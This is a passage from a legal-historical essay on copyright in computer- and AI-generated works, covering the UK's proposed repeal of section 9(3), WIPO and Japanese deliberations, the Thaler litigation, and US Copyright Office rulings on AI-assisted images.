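The proposal is conditional, and the government did not publish a draft bill or a date. Lawyers read it cautiously. Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026), published a week later, told clients that ministers had made no concrete policy decisions and would gather more information on computer-generated works. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, a legal commentary, describes the position as keeping the rule under review with a preference for removing it. That seems accurate, although the government's report is worded a little more firmly.

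Removal would mainly affect text and still images generated entirely by AI. A photographer who edits a picture with an AI tool would keep her copyright, as would anyone else whose creative choices come through in an AI-assisted work. AI-generated music and video could still be protected as sound recordings and films. If a system composed and performed a song without human creative input, nobody could lawfully copy the recording without permission, but anyone could sing the tune.

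The American law firm Proskauer objects that the rule, though flawed, gives people a starting point for deciding who owns AI output, and that the government has not proposed a replacement. If the output has no copyright, there is none to allocate, and a developer and its customer can settle anything else between them by contract. But the customer would lose a fallback against third parties. At present, someone who cannot prove enough creative input can still claim to have made the arrangements for creating the work, though no one knows whether that claim would succeed.

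The government also noted that the United States and China attract more investment in AI than Britain although neither has a comparable rule, which may mean that such protection makes little difference to investment. This evidence is weak because the two countries differ from Britain in size, capital and much else, but it does count against Young's expectation that investors would need the rule to proceed with confidence.

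The British government names India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore as having similar protection, and Goold adds Ireland, which legislated in 2000. A&O Shearman's *Ownership of AI-generated content in the UK* calls Britain one of the few countries with a specific framework.

The government says the rule has had little testing in those places either. Hong Kong's government consulted on copyright and AI in July 2024, and *Reviving 'computer-generated works'* (2025) considers whether the territory should adapt its version of the rule to take advantage of AI. Legislatures that copied the British wording could keep it even if Britain repeals it.

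The government moved slowly at some stages and quickly at others. It took nine years from the Whitford report to state its own position in 1986, then abandoned that position in eighteen months, at a time when few people outside industry and research had any computer-generated works to protect. More than 37 years passed between the Act of November 1988 and the proposal of March 2026, though ministers had first named removal as their preference about fifteen months before the proposal. For most of this time, neither the courts nor the public gave them much reason to reconsider, because an unused rule produces few disputes and so little evidence that it is faulty.

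Repeal was still the government's preferred option in the summer of 2026, according to *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* by the London law firm RPC.

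## International bodies and Japan study the question and make no rule

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires each member country to protect the works of other members' authors as it protects those of its own. The treaty dates from 1886 and does not define "author". This became a problem when Britain adopted section 9(3) in 1988. A British company could own the copyright in a weather map that nobody had drawn, but it was unclear whether France or Japan had to protect the map too.

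Two United Nations agencies, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and UNESCO, had been discussing computer-made works for almost a decade by then. WIPO administers the Berne Convention, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, administered a rival copyright treaty. Japan had begun its own studies earlier, in 1973. All three produced documents, but none made a binding rule on who the author of such a work is.

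### Paris, 1982

Jean-Claude Risset, a French composer of computer music, discussed the subject in *Copyright problems arising from the use of computers for creation of works* (1979), written for WIPO's monthly review. Government experts then met in Paris in December 1980 (WIPO, 1981) and again in June 1982, when they adopted recommendations for national legislators.

Thirty countries sent delegates to the second meeting. OMPI's *Le Droit d'auteur* (1982), the French edition of WIPO's review, lists Michael Keplinger, formerly CONTU's senior attorney, as a vice-chairman. The delegates were mainly interested in the storage of protected works in computers, the issue that had led to CONTU. Twelve of their eighteen recommendations deal with storage, and the other six deal with works that people create by computer.

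On those works, the delegates advised countries to regard the computer above all as a technical means that people use to get the results they want. In principle, copyright could belong only to whoever supplied the creative element that the finished work needed to qualify for protection. A programmer could be a co-author only by making such a contribution. This was more careful than CONTU's rule that the author is whoever employs the computer, because it depended on what a person had contributed.

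WIPO and UNESCO staff had drafted three examples. In the first, a program can produce only one work, and its author is whoever supplied the instructions, perhaps jointly with a programmer who did creative work. In the second, a program can produce several results, and the author personally chooses among them and so is the author of the final version. In the third, an outsider makes the final choice, which by itself does not count as creation.

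These examples can be applied to the composer who lends a friend a program for writing tunes. Under the third example, the friend does not become an author by keeping the best of fifty tunes. Under the second, the composer is the author if he runs the program and chooses a tune himself. The same choice counts toward authorship only when the composer makes it, presumably because he is finishing something he began. The examples leave open who, if anyone, is the author of the tune the friend chose.

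The delegates expressed doubts about this part of the draft and made several proposals. They agreed to recommend only general principles and moved the examples into the report of the meeting. They also concluded that computers required no change to the principles of copyright for the moment ("pour le moment").

### Stanford and the plan for a protocol

In 1989 and 1990 WIPO worked on model provisions that legislatures could have chosen to include in national copyright laws, but the provisions remained a draft. In autumn 1989 WIPO's member states began a more ambitious plan by asking its staff to examine a possible protocol to the Berne Convention. Changing the convention required unanimity, but a protocol would bind only the countries that joined it.

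Computer-made works were on the agenda from the start. The instructions to the staff, reprinted in WIPO's *Copyright* (1992), listed computer programs, sound recordings and "computer-generated works" as subject matter on which governments seemed to interpret their obligations differently.

WIPO also held a symposium on AI and intellectual property at Stanford University from 25 to 27 March 1991. The 306-page proceedings (WIPO, 1991) include Reichman's (1991) paper, *Proprietary Rights in Computer-Generated Productions*. When WIPO's staff summarised the symposium for governments, however, they described a debate about the AI systems themselves. Some participants thought expert systems should be a special category of program, while others considered them ordinary combinations of programs and databases. The staff preferred the second view because they could not see what a special status would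 involve.

The staff misjudged which systems would matter. They set aside systems for perception and natural language as "still in research stages" and less relevant to copyright. They noted that neural networks were believed to "learn" on their own, and suggested further study in case these needed a different answer. Today's systems for producing text and pictures combine all three. But the staff were right about what was in commercial use in 1991, and they identified the technology most likely to upset their conclusion.

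### WIPO's alternative to section 9(3)

The staff proposed a rule for works made by computer. They doubted the premise of section 9(3), that a computer could create a work without any human creative contribution, "at least at the present time". They thought the usual difficulty was instead that too many people had contributed for anyone to separate their shares. They compared this to a collective work, such as an encyclopedia, and proposed the term "computer-produced work" for a work in which human contributions had merged so completely that attributing authorship was impossible.

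The staff rejected the British premise but adopted most of the British rules. The first owner would be the person or company that made the arrangements needed to create the work. The work would carry no moral rights, and protection would last 50 years from when it was made, or 25 for applied art. Members of the protocol would have to protect one another's computer-produced works, which would have settled the question about the weather map.

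The definition fits OTA's imaginary program "Minstrel", whose rules gradually came to reflect a composer's taste until nobody could say whose music it was writing. It fits "Push Button Bertha" less well, because the two men who wrote that program were known and their contributions could be identified. It is even harder to apply to a program that runs with very little human input, because there may be too few creative contributions to merge. The staff assumed that such contributions "unquestionably do exist", much as CONTU had assumed that a human always directs the machine.

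The proposal also departed from the 1982 recommendations, which gave the copyright to whoever had supplied the creative element. If those recommendations count as WIPO's position, the revision lag was a little over nine years, from June 1982 to the formal proposal in 1991. That is much shorter than Britain's lag, but it was officials who proposed the change, and governments still had to agree to it.

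### "Premature"

Experts from 45 countries and the European Commission discussed the proposal in Geneva from 4 to 8 November 1991. Everyone who spoke on computer-produced works thought it would be premature to include them in a protocol, and the subject went no further in the negotiations. The process produced treaties five years later.

The participants agreed on timing but held at least three incompatible views. Britain's delegates defended section 9(3) as a "safety net" for material such as computerised satellite weather data, where a human contribution was absent or doubtful. They suggested studying an international version of their own rule instead of inventing a new category, and one other delegation supported them. Other participants thought that works with no human author were very rare if they existed at all, but accepted that there might be a middle category like the one WIPO's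 staff had described. They disagreed about whether this category was separate or a kind of collective work. Another group wanted the convention to protect only works that identifiable authors had made with a computer's help.

More time might have shown how common authorless works were, but it could not have shown whether copyright should protect them. The last group in particular used "premature" as a polite way to refuse.

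But disagreement does not fully explain why the subject disappeared. The experts disagreed at greater length about computer programs, including when a buyer may take one apart to see how it works. Some thought that even mentioning programs would imply that the convention did not already protect them. The chairman still left WIPO's staff free to bring back a revised paper on programs, and he kept databases on the agenda.

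Programs and databases had organised industries behind them. The 39 non-governmental organisations at the meeting included the Business Software Alliance and the Information Industry Association, whose representatives spoke about the protection their members already had or wanted to keep. Companies with computer-produced weather maps to protect do not seem to have sent anyone. Only one organisation's observer mentioned computer-produced works in the opening discussion. He represented the International Literary and Artistic Association, which campaigns for authors' rights, and he wanted such works left out.

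The WIPO Copyright Treaty of December 1996 reflects this difference. It has an article on computer programs and another on databases, but nothing on works made by computers. Its text is reprinted with Indonesia's ratification decree, *Keputusan Presiden Nomor 19 Tahun 1997 tentang Pengesahan WIPO Copyright Treaty* (1997).

In 1991, some of the experts asked WIPO to keep studying AI and return to it if necessary. WIPO held its first Conversation on Intellectual Property and Artificial Intelligence almost 28 years later, on 27 September 2019. According to WIPO's summary, the Director General opened it by speaking about AI's growing importance, its economic effects and the technology gap. WIPO has since held more sessions and widened them to other new technologies. The sessions are for exchanging views and have not led to a treaty or a model law on authorship.

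The long gap after 1991 looks more like neglect than anything that came before it. Governments considered a specific proposal that year and rejected it, but nobody seems to have been responsible for checking later whether their reasons still applied. The lack of a treaty since 2019 is weak evidence of neglect, because countries that have answered the question differently have little reason to accept a common rule.

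### Intent and contribution in Japan

Japan had only one legal system to consider, and its advisers stayed much closer to one answer. The Copyright Council, a government advisory body, reported on computers in 1973, five years before CONTU. It broadly viewed them as tools that people used to make works.

In 1986 the council gave the subject to a new subcommittee. MEXT's *Japanese Government Policies in Education, Science and Culture 1993* (1993), a government white paper, lists the works the subcommittee was considering: computer graphics, machine translation, computer music, and programs and databases that computers produced automatically. The subcommittee had to decide whether existing law could deal with these works and who would own them. It reported in November 1993.

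The subcommittee's test had two main parts. First, the person had to intend to use the computer to express thoughts or feelings, and had to contribute creatively to the result. Second, the result had to look like a creative work. The intent could be quite general, and the person did not have to know in advance exactly what would come out. Noll's falling lines would not have defeated his claim, since he had set out to make a picture and had written the program that made it. The subcommittee did not propose to amend the law.

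AI returned to the agenda in the 2010s. *ＡＩ生成物と著作権について* (2023), a summary by the Japanese government's intellectual property headquarters (知的財産戦略本部), records how an expert panel divided the issues in March 2017. The panel thought the government should move ahead with rules for using copyrighted works as training data. Its list of issues for continued study included the degree of human creative contribution to AI output and the risk that people might try to escape liability for infringement by falsely claiming to have used AI.

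Japan's legislature passed an amendment covering training data in May 2018, little more than a year later. It allowed people to use works without permission for purposes such as data analysis, within limits. As in the United States after CONTU, lawmakers acted quickly on the computer question that already affected an industry. The panel had also considered computer authorship, but wanted to wait to see how the technology developed and to work from concrete cases.

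### The 2024 "General Understanding"

By 2023, Japanese artists, AI companies and users were asking how copyright applied to generative AI. A subcommittee of the Council for Cultural Affairs met seven times between July 2023 and February 2024. Its thirteen members included a judge from the Tokyo District Court's intellectual property division. The council's *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), known in English as the "General Understanding on AI and Copyright", devotes about two of its 45 pages to whether AI output is a copyrighted work. Most of the rest concerns training and infringement.

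The subcommittee began from the statutory definitions of a work as a creative expression of thoughts or feelings and an author as a person who creates a work. AI cannot be an author because it has no legal personality. A person who uses AI can be an author if their creative contributions are sufficient in total, but effort alone does not count toward that total.

The subcommittee drew on disputes over joint authorship to judge contributions. One of the cases it cited concerned *Chieko-shō*, a collection of Kōtarō Takamura's poems about his wife. A publisher had suggested the collection and gathered material for it, but Japan's Supreme Court held in 1993 that the poet was the author of the compilation. Someone who gives an AI system only an idea is in a similar position to the publisher.

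Under Japanese copyright law, the picture made for the woman who asked for a woodcut of a lighthouse would probably not qualify as a work, because her prompt gave only a subject and a technique, which are ideas. A longer prompt would help her only if it described creative expression in detail rather than adding more ideas.

If she runs the same prompt 500 times and picks the best result, neither the number of attempts nor the choice strengthens her claim to copyright. If she studies each picture and revises her instructions, moving the tower and changing the line of the waves, her contributions may add up to enough for the picture to be protected. If she paints over the sky herself, she will normally have copyright in the sky she painted, whether or not the rest is protected.

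The subcommittee's view of selection resembles the third example from Paris in 1982. But the subcommittee was slightly more open to treating selection as creative, because the law already recognises some creative activities that involve choosing, and an AI user's choices might form part of one.

The test has therefore changed less than the technology. Creative contribution still decides most cases, and the 2024 factors are a guide to finding it in prompts. Creative intent has become less prominent. The subcommittee mentioned it when listing AI users' questions, but considered only contribution when it analyzed output. This is understandable, because almost everyone who prompts an AI for a picture intends to create one, so a test of intent would exclude very few people.

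Japan's reasons also explain why repeated study produced no new rule. The subcommittee assumed that people should use AI as an advanced tool and take responsibility for what they do with it, citing the government's principles for a human-centred AI society. This is a view about how AI should fit into society, so better software does not refute it. WIPO's staff in 1991, by contrast, had relied partly on doubts about what computers could do, which later systems could disprove. Japan seems to have made no rule mainly because it was satisfied with existing law, although the same assumption makes it easy to avoid asking who should own output when nobody contributed enough to count as its author.

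The subcommittee mentioned two partial answers. Copying unprotected output might be a civil wrong if it harmed someone's business interests, though a 2011 Supreme Court ruling limits this to special circumstances. A seller who licenses unprotected output as a copyrighted work might be liable for breach of contract or fraud. US officials had foreseen much the same problem in 1965. The subcommittee thought more discussion was needed on whether copyright law should deal with the problem.

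### Guidance without a ruling

The 2024 document has no legal force, as its first page states. The subcommittee explained that copyright concerns rights between private parties, so courts must interpret it case by case. Japan had few rulings on generative AI, and the subcommittee did not want worried artists and companies to wait for more. It did not call for an immediate amendment but promised to review its views as cases, technology and foreign law developed. According to SOFTIC (2024), a Japanese centre for software law, the Agency for Cultural Affairs described the document as a more precise interpretation of existing law.

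A public comment on the draft, *「AI と著作権に関する考え方について（素案）」に対する意見* (2024), argued that even this went too far, because the advisers had given views on contested and purely hypothetical cases that courts should decide when real disputes arise. The objection concerned training data more than authorship, but it applies to both. A company's lawyers will probably follow official guidance whether or not it is binding, and a cautious company may never bring the case that would test it.

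Okumura (2024), in *AI生成表現の著作物性*, compared Japan with the United States and China and found the same starting point in all three. A person who uses AI as a tool can be an author, and what AI generates autonomously is not a work. Japan would therefore still have had difficulty telling the two apart if it had followed a foreign model.

Rulings may also be scarce because many people make things with AI only for themselves. In *生成 AI による創作で「文化」が変わる*, a 2026 paper for the Tokyo Foundation, Fujita argues that AI lets people turn memories and fantasies into stories, songs and pictures that only they or a few others want. Few strangers would copy such a work, so its maker has little reason to find out who owns it.

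In November 2025, the *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that police in Chiba, near Tokyo, had referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors on suspicion of copying another man's AI-generated image for a book cover. The image's maker had reportedly given the system more than 20,000 instructions. The referral does not settle whether copyright protects the image, and under Japan's 2024 guidance the number of instructions would not settle it either. A court would need to know how many of them the maker wrote in response to a picture he had already seen, and what changes he asked for.

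## Stephen Thaler asks US law to accept a work with no human author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, told the US Copyright Office that a machine had created a picture on its own, whereas the maker of the image in the Chiba case could point to instructions he had written. An AI system Thaler had built, the Creativity Machine, produced the two-dimensional image, which he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". On the registration form he named the machine as the author and himself as the claimant, and gave "ownership of the machine" as the basis of his claim.

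Officials had predicted in 1965 that many applicants would not mention the computer, but Thaler's form described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". His application directly raised the officials' old question of whether a person or a machine had made the work. In a note quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*, he asked the Office to register the picture as a work for hire belonging to the machine's owner.

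This left almost no facts to dispute. Thaler's lawyer, Abbott, later told the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the case was a "clean vehicle" for deciding whether such works can have copyright. But to get that clarity, Thaler gave up the easier argument that he was the author because he had built and used the machine.

### Seven years of refusals

Official documents give different dates for Thaler's application. Millett's opinion for the appeals court gives 19 May 2019, while the Copyright Office's final decision and Thaler's petition give 3 November 2018. The trial judge, Howell (2023), gives no date. Nobody explains the gap of six and a half months, which probably accounts for the different years in secondary accounts. The dates of later events in the case are not in doubt.

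| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 3 November 2018 or 19 May 2019 | |
| First refusal | 12 August 2019 | 9 months or 12 weeks |
| Second refusal | 30 March 2020 | 7½ months |
| Refusal by the Office's Review Board | 14 February 2022 | 22½ months |
| District court judgment | 18 August 2023 | 18 months |
| Appeals court judgment | 18 March 2025 | 19 months |
| Supreme Court denies review | 2 March 2026 | 11½ months |

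The process took about seven years and four months from the earlier application date, or six years and nine months from the later one. The courts account for just over four years of either total. Thaler took about two months to ask for a decision from the Review Board, which hears final appeals within the Office, and the Board took more than twenty months to answer. After losing there, he took three and a half months to sue, going by the complaint date that The Fashion Law lists.

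Little of this was decision lag, because the Office had required a human author in its manual since 1973 and applied that rule in its first letter to Thaler. He contested the rule for years, but the answer stayed the same. The Review Board ruled before image generators came into wide public use, but by the time the Supreme Court considered his petition, millions of people could make pictures by typing a request.

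### From celestial beings to a monkey

Howell called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". She relied partly on the 1909 copyright act, which let a "person" secure copyright for "his work", and on a House report saying that Congress had carried the old standard of authorship into the 1976 act "without change". The 1909 wording is weaker evidence than she suggested, because lawyers also use "person" for companies.

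She also reviewed earlier claims involving non-human creators. Courts had considered a book of revelations from celestial beings, letters dictated by a spirit called Phylos the Thibetan, a garden in Chicago, and photographs that a monkey took of himself. Thaler could not name a case in which a court had recognised copyright in a work that originated with a non-human.

None of these cases involved a computer, and the one about celestial beings supports the claims of people who use AI more than it supports AI authorship. The judges upheld the copyright in that book because human beings had chosen the questions, then selected and arranged the answers. They did not need to decide who had dictated the text. Someone who questions a chatbot and arranges its replies could make a similar claim, at least to the arrangement.

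### Heirs, signatures and intentions

On appeal, Millett and two colleagues relied mainly on the words of the 1976 act. The act does not define "author", so they inferred what an author must be from its other provisions. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. When an author dies, a widow, widower, children or grandchildren can inherit the right to cancel certain transfers of the copyright. The owner must sign a transfer. An unpublished work is protected whatever the author's nationality or domicile. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions.

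These rules don't make sense if the author is a machine. Nobody could say when the copyright in Thaler's picture would expire, because the Creativity Machine has no lifespan to measure, and it has no surviving spouse who could inherit from it. Where the act mentions machines and computer programs, it treats them as things that people own, use and repair.

Millett did not claim that any one of these provisions settles the matter. Plenty of authors have no children. She also conceded that married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even though the law barred them from owning copyrights, which is hard to reconcile with another of her arguments, that an entity unable to own property cannot be an author. Her case depends on the provisions taken together, which show fairly convincingly that Congress had human authors in mind.

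The statute's references to lifespans and heirs are weaker evidence that Congress meant to exclude machines, because legislators who had never thought about the question could have written the same rules. Abbott (2026) argues similarly in *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the statute mentions lifespans and heirs because many authors have historically been natural persons.

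Most of Millett's reasons would still apply to better machines. For example, a program has no heirs, however well it paints. But her remark that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything" is a claim about machines that someone could one day challenge with evidence. She acknowledged that people might eventually build machines that respond to economic incentives, such as the android Data from *Star Trek*, and left that problem to Congress and the Copyright Office.

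### How the court used CONTU

Judges generally assume that Congress keeps a legal term's settled meaning when it reuses the term. Millett therefore cited Kaminstein's 1965 report and the 1973 manual to show that "author" already meant a human being when Congress passed the 1976 act. She also cited CONTU's conclusion that a computer contributes no authorship.

CONTU is the least convincing part of this history because the commissioners reported two years after the act. Millett tried to make up for this by citing summaries of their earlier meetings, where nobody had suggested that a computer could be an author. But the first report on new works mentioned in the summaries came up in November 1976, a month after the act became law. If the commissioners had not yet taken up the question, their silence is weak evidence of what Congress understood.

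CONTU's reasoning also fits Thaler's case badly, because its rule that the author is whoever employs the computer would make Thaler the author and his form, which named the machine, mistaken. Millett adopted the commissioners' conclusion that the machine is not an author, but did not have to decide whether they were right to treat its user as the author.

Abbott dismissed the human authorship requirement as coming from "the musings of a former Register of Copyrights". He complained that the Office had never explained what the "traditional elements of authorship" are, although the 1965 passage he quoted lists several. He made a stronger argument in his reply brief, citing a 1989 decision in which the Supreme Court refused to treat Congress's silence about the word "employee" as approval of earlier rulings. The old practice supports Millett's reading of the statute, but it would not be enough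 without the statute's text.

### Companies as authors

Thaler's best argument was that American law already recognizes nonhuman authors. Companies and governments have been authors of works made for hire for more than a century. A film studio has no lifespan or surviving spouse, so the Copyright Act measures its copyright from publication or creation instead. It is fair to ask why lacking such human attributes should disqualify the Creativity Machine when it does not disqualify a studio.

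Millett answered that the act says an employer "is considered the author", not that it is the author. In her reading, a human employee creates the work and the law instantly transfers the authorship to the employer, so the studio is an author only because people wrote, shot and edited the film.

Abbott replied with two definitions from the act that he thought used "author" more broadly. One, used to decide whether a work counts as American, refers to authors that are "legal entities" with headquarters in the United States. This shows that companies can be authors, but they could still get their authorship from employees, and the Creativity Machine was not a legal entity either. He also quoted the definition of an anonymous work as one "of which no natural person is identified as author", but left out the words "on the copies or phonorecords". The full definition is about whose name appears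 on the copies, so an anonymous work can still have a human author.

Thaler also tried to apply the rule on works made for hire directly, with himself as the employer and the machine as his employee. IPWatchdog's *Thaler Loses AI-Authorship Fight at U.S. Copyright Office* (2022) reports that the Review Board rejected this argument because a machine cannot enter into a binding contract, whether for employment or for a commissioned work. Howell agreed, noting that the statute refers to "his or her employment" and requires the parties to sign an agreement for a commissioned work. She added that the rule only determines who owns an existing copyright, and this picture had never had one.

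The last reason depends on the human authorship requirement, so it could not persuade anyone who rejected that requirement. The objection about contracts applies either way, because even a judge who accepted a machine as an author would have to explain how the machine had agreed to work for Thaler.

Thaler argued in the alternative from accession, a rule of property law under which the owner of a cow owns her calf and the owner of money in a bank account owns the interest. By analogy, he said, the owner of an AI system owns its output. Government lawyers replied in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) that owning the machine might entitle him to a physical copy of the picture. But the Copyright Act separates ownership of an object from ownership of the copyright in it, so owning a print would not let him stop others from copying the image.

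Thaler also argued that refusing copyright would discourage people from developing and using creative AI. Millett answered that machines do not respond to economic incentives, a point OTA had made in 1986, and that people can still hold copyright in works they make with AI's help. But an AI user has that copyright only if they did enough to count as an author, and Millett did not say how much was enough.

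### The claim he made too late

In the district court Thaler described his role differently, saying that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI" and that he controlled it entirely. Howell would not consider this, because a judge reviewing an agency's decision has to use the facts the agency had. Thaler had told the Office that the machine worked autonomously, and had confirmed it in both requests for reconsideration. In the appeals court he devoted one sentence of his opening brief to the issue, and the judges held that he had lost the right to raise it.

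Abbott later said that Thaler had denied only "traditional" human authorship, and that the phrase "without any creative contribution from a human actor", which the government kept quoting, came from the Office, not Thaler. This is correct, and Thaler had also told the Office that he was the machine's programmer and user. But building a machine is not the same as contributing to a particular picture, and Thaler had not told the Office what he contributed to this picture.

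Abbott also pointed out that photographers get copyright in lucky shots, and he quoted Judge Frank on accidental variations. These comparisons would have helped Thaler if he had said that he chose the picture or made it his own. Sauer and colleagues observed that none of the photographers in Abbott's cases had named the camera as the author.

The appeals court therefore did not decide whether a person who made and used an AI system can be the author of its output, which CLL's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* calls "the crucial question". It also did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, as the Copyright Office had argued. If the Constitution does, Congress could not use its copyright power to protect works without one. The court did not address how much a person must contribute to an AI-assisted work, a question the Office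 was already answering for pictures that people had made by prompting.

### What the Supreme Court did on 2 March 2026

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal and gave no reasons. It did not rule that AI cannot be an author, although it is often said to have done so.

The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases, and four of the nine justices must vote to take one. When it denies review, the lower court's judgment stands, so Thaler could not register the picture. The denial does not mean the justices agreed with Millett, and it creates no precedent. Her opinion binds federal trial judges in Washington, but an appeals court elsewhere could disagree with it, and the Supreme Court could then take that case. Sterne Kessler, a law firm, accurately describes the denial as the end of an effort to secure copyright in one work.

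According to SCOTUSblog's record of the case, the government waived its right to respond to Thaler's petition, but the Supreme Court asked for a response in November 2025. Sauer and colleagues then gave the justices several reasons to decline the case, whichever side was right. The appeals courts were not in conflict, because none had accepted a non-human author. Thaler's own form had narrowed the case to machines as sole authors. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material between March 2023 and January 2025, so the refusal did not threaten everyone who used AI. The justices had also turned down Thaler's petition in 2023 to have an AI system recognised as an inventor under patent law.

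In a brief filed on 9 February 2026, Abbott urged them not to wait for courts to disagree. He said American businesses were already at a disadvantage because Britain and China protected AI-generated works, and he quoted section 9(3) as evidence. A little over five weeks later, the British government proposed to remove section 9(3)'s protection. Thaler had also taken the picture to India's copyright office.

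## The US Copyright Office and generative AI, 2022 to 2026

Thaler told the Copyright Office that no human had made his picture. Most applicants who use image generators say they made theirs, so the Office has to decide how much of each picture is the applicant's own work. It first did this with two applications from September 2022, neither of which mentioned AI.

### A comic book without its pictures

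On 15 September 2022, the Office registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, an 18-page comic book by Kris Kashtanova, according to Cooley's *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel* (2023). Kashtanova had written the text and produced the images with Midjourney, a commercial system that makes pictures from a typed description, or prompt. Officials learned from press accounts that Kashtanova had used Midjourney. According to Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright?*, they gave notice on 28 October that they would cancel the registration unless Kashtanova could show human authorship. Officials had predicted this kind of mistaken registration in 1965.

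Kashtanova's lawyer argued that Midjourney was merely a tool. As a fallback, he argued that Kashtanova had selected and arranged the text and images, which is enough for copyright in a compilation. In January 2023 the Office's online records listed the registration as cancelled, but officials told IPWatchdog that this was a system error and that they had not yet decided (*Copyright Office Pilot Public Records System Mistakenly Reflects Cancellation of Registration*, 2023).

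On 21 February the Office accepted the fallback argument and replaced the registration with a narrower one, which covered the text and the arrangement of text and pictures but not the pictures themselves. Another publisher could not reprint the book, but could probably sell one of its images as a poster.

Kashtanova had described using trial and error with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts", a phrase that government lawyers later quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials did not think this made Kashtanova the author of the images, though they accepted that edits to individual images could count as human authorship. They also limited their reasoning to Midjourney. Crowell & Moring's *US Copyright Office Allows Registration of Artistic Work That Contains AI-Generated Images* notes that the officials'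 letter allowed that other AI systems might work differently.

### The duty to disclose

On 16 March 2023, the Office published guidance requiring all applicants to disclose any AI-generated material in their work that is more than trivial, and to briefly describe what the human author contributed. The registration covers only the human contribution. Applicants do not have to list their tools or estimate percentages.

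In the guidance, officials compared prompts to the instructions a customer gives a commissioned artist. Their example was a request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user chooses the subject and style, but the system decides the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line. The officials also reused Kaminstein's 1965 question about who had conceived and executed the work.

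Applicants must now disclose their use of AI, whereas officials in 1965 apparently did not ask about the computer's role. The rule still depends on applicants' honesty, but they have a reason to comply. Courts can invalidate a registration if the owner knowingly left out facts that would have led the Office to refuse it, so someone who hides the use of AI may lose a lawsuit years later.

### 624 prompts

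On 21 September 2022, six days after the Office registered *Zarya*, Jason Allen applied to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that had won an art prize at a state fair. He named himself as the sole author. The examiner knew from national press coverage of the prize that Allen had used Midjourney, and asked what he had done himself.

Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced a grid of four pictures each time, or about 2,500 in all. He asked for variations on those he liked and eventually accepted one. He then enlarged it, corrected flaws and other details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with another AI program.

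He would not show the Office his prompts, because he thought that would be like explaining a magic trick. He described them only in general terms, saying they covered the subject, tone, colours, composition and period style, among other things. This weakened his case, because nobody could compare his last prompt with the picture to see how much of the picture he had specified.

The examiner agreed that Allen had added "new creative authorship" after Midjourney produced the image, and offered to consider registering that part if he excluded the rest. When Allen declined, the Office refused his application, and it upheld the refusal twice on reconsideration. The Office had objected to Allen's claim to the whole picture, although people often cite the case as proof that nobody can register a picture made with Midjourney.

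### Ten thousand comments

On 30 August 2023, the Office asked the public whether the user of an AI system could be the author of its output, and whether Congress should change the law. It received more than 10,000 comments, including one from a class of middle school students. The comments came from every US state and 67 countries.

About half the comments dealt with copyright in AI output. Most commenters on this question agreed that existing law was adequate and that material generated wholly by AI has no copyright, but they disagreed about prompts. Universal Music compared the user to someone who asks a musician friend for a pretty love song in a major key and then claims to have co-written it. Pamela Samuelson and two other law professors thought that a person whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception should be its author. In 1986 Samuelson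 had favoured the user mainly as the most convenient owner. The later argument was about who had created the work, so the Office could accept it without a new statute.

### Why the Office rejected prompts alone

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2*, published on 29 January 2025, concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors, "given current generally available technology".

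The Copyright Office reasoned from disputes between people who order a work and people who make it. In one, an organisation conceived a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, which an appeals court held were only ideas. In another, a man collected maps and told a printer exactly how to combine them. He could be the author because the printer's job amounted to transcription. An author can therefore leave the execution to someone else, as long as that person's work is "rote or mechanical".

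Officials next had to show that an AI system does more than transcribe. They asked Google's Gemini for a professional photo of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, with instructions about fog, lighting and framing. The picture included the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the "highly detailed wood" they had requested. The system determined the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and gave it a human hand to hold the newspaper. When officials entered the same prompt again, the system produced a very different cat.

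This example shows that the Office judges control by whether the user decided the details that copyright protects, although one loosely written prompt cannot show that every prompt leaves gaps of this size. Officials accepted that a very detailed prompt could contain some of the protected details, but said the user still would not control how the system turned them into a picture. They added that some systems rewrite the user's prompt before acting on it, which further weakens the link between the prompt and the picture.

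The second cat is weaker evidence than it looks. Officials themselves noted that Midjourney's users can fix the seed, the number from which the system starts, and then get nearly the same picture each time they repeat a prompt. Noll's "random" numbers of 1963 could be repeated in a similar way. But fixing the seed gives the user no more control over what the picture looks like. The Office acknowledged this distinction, writing that the issue is the degree of human control, not whether the outcome is predictable.

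Perkins Coie's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance* criticizes officials for not clearly explaining why an AI user cannot count as overseeing and directing the work, as a customer does with a human artist. The criticism is fair, because officials drew this contrast without developing it, but it doesn't help the user much. Even a customer who supervises an artist closely is often not an author, so a user with less control has a weaker claim.

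A better objection is that the courts in the older cases were choosing between two people. The customer lost because the sculptor or programmer had a better claim. When the other party is a machine, rejecting the user's claim leaves the work without an author. The Office accepts that result, but precedents about how to divide authorship between people are an imperfect guide to whether a work should have an author at all.

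### What an AI user can own

The Office will protect a human author's own work if it is still visible in the output. Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses and stems, gave the drawing to an AI system, and asked for a photorealistic cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. The output kept the outline of the mask, the placement of the features and the arrangement of the stems and leaves. The Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*, for those elements but not for the realistic lips, shading and light that the system added.

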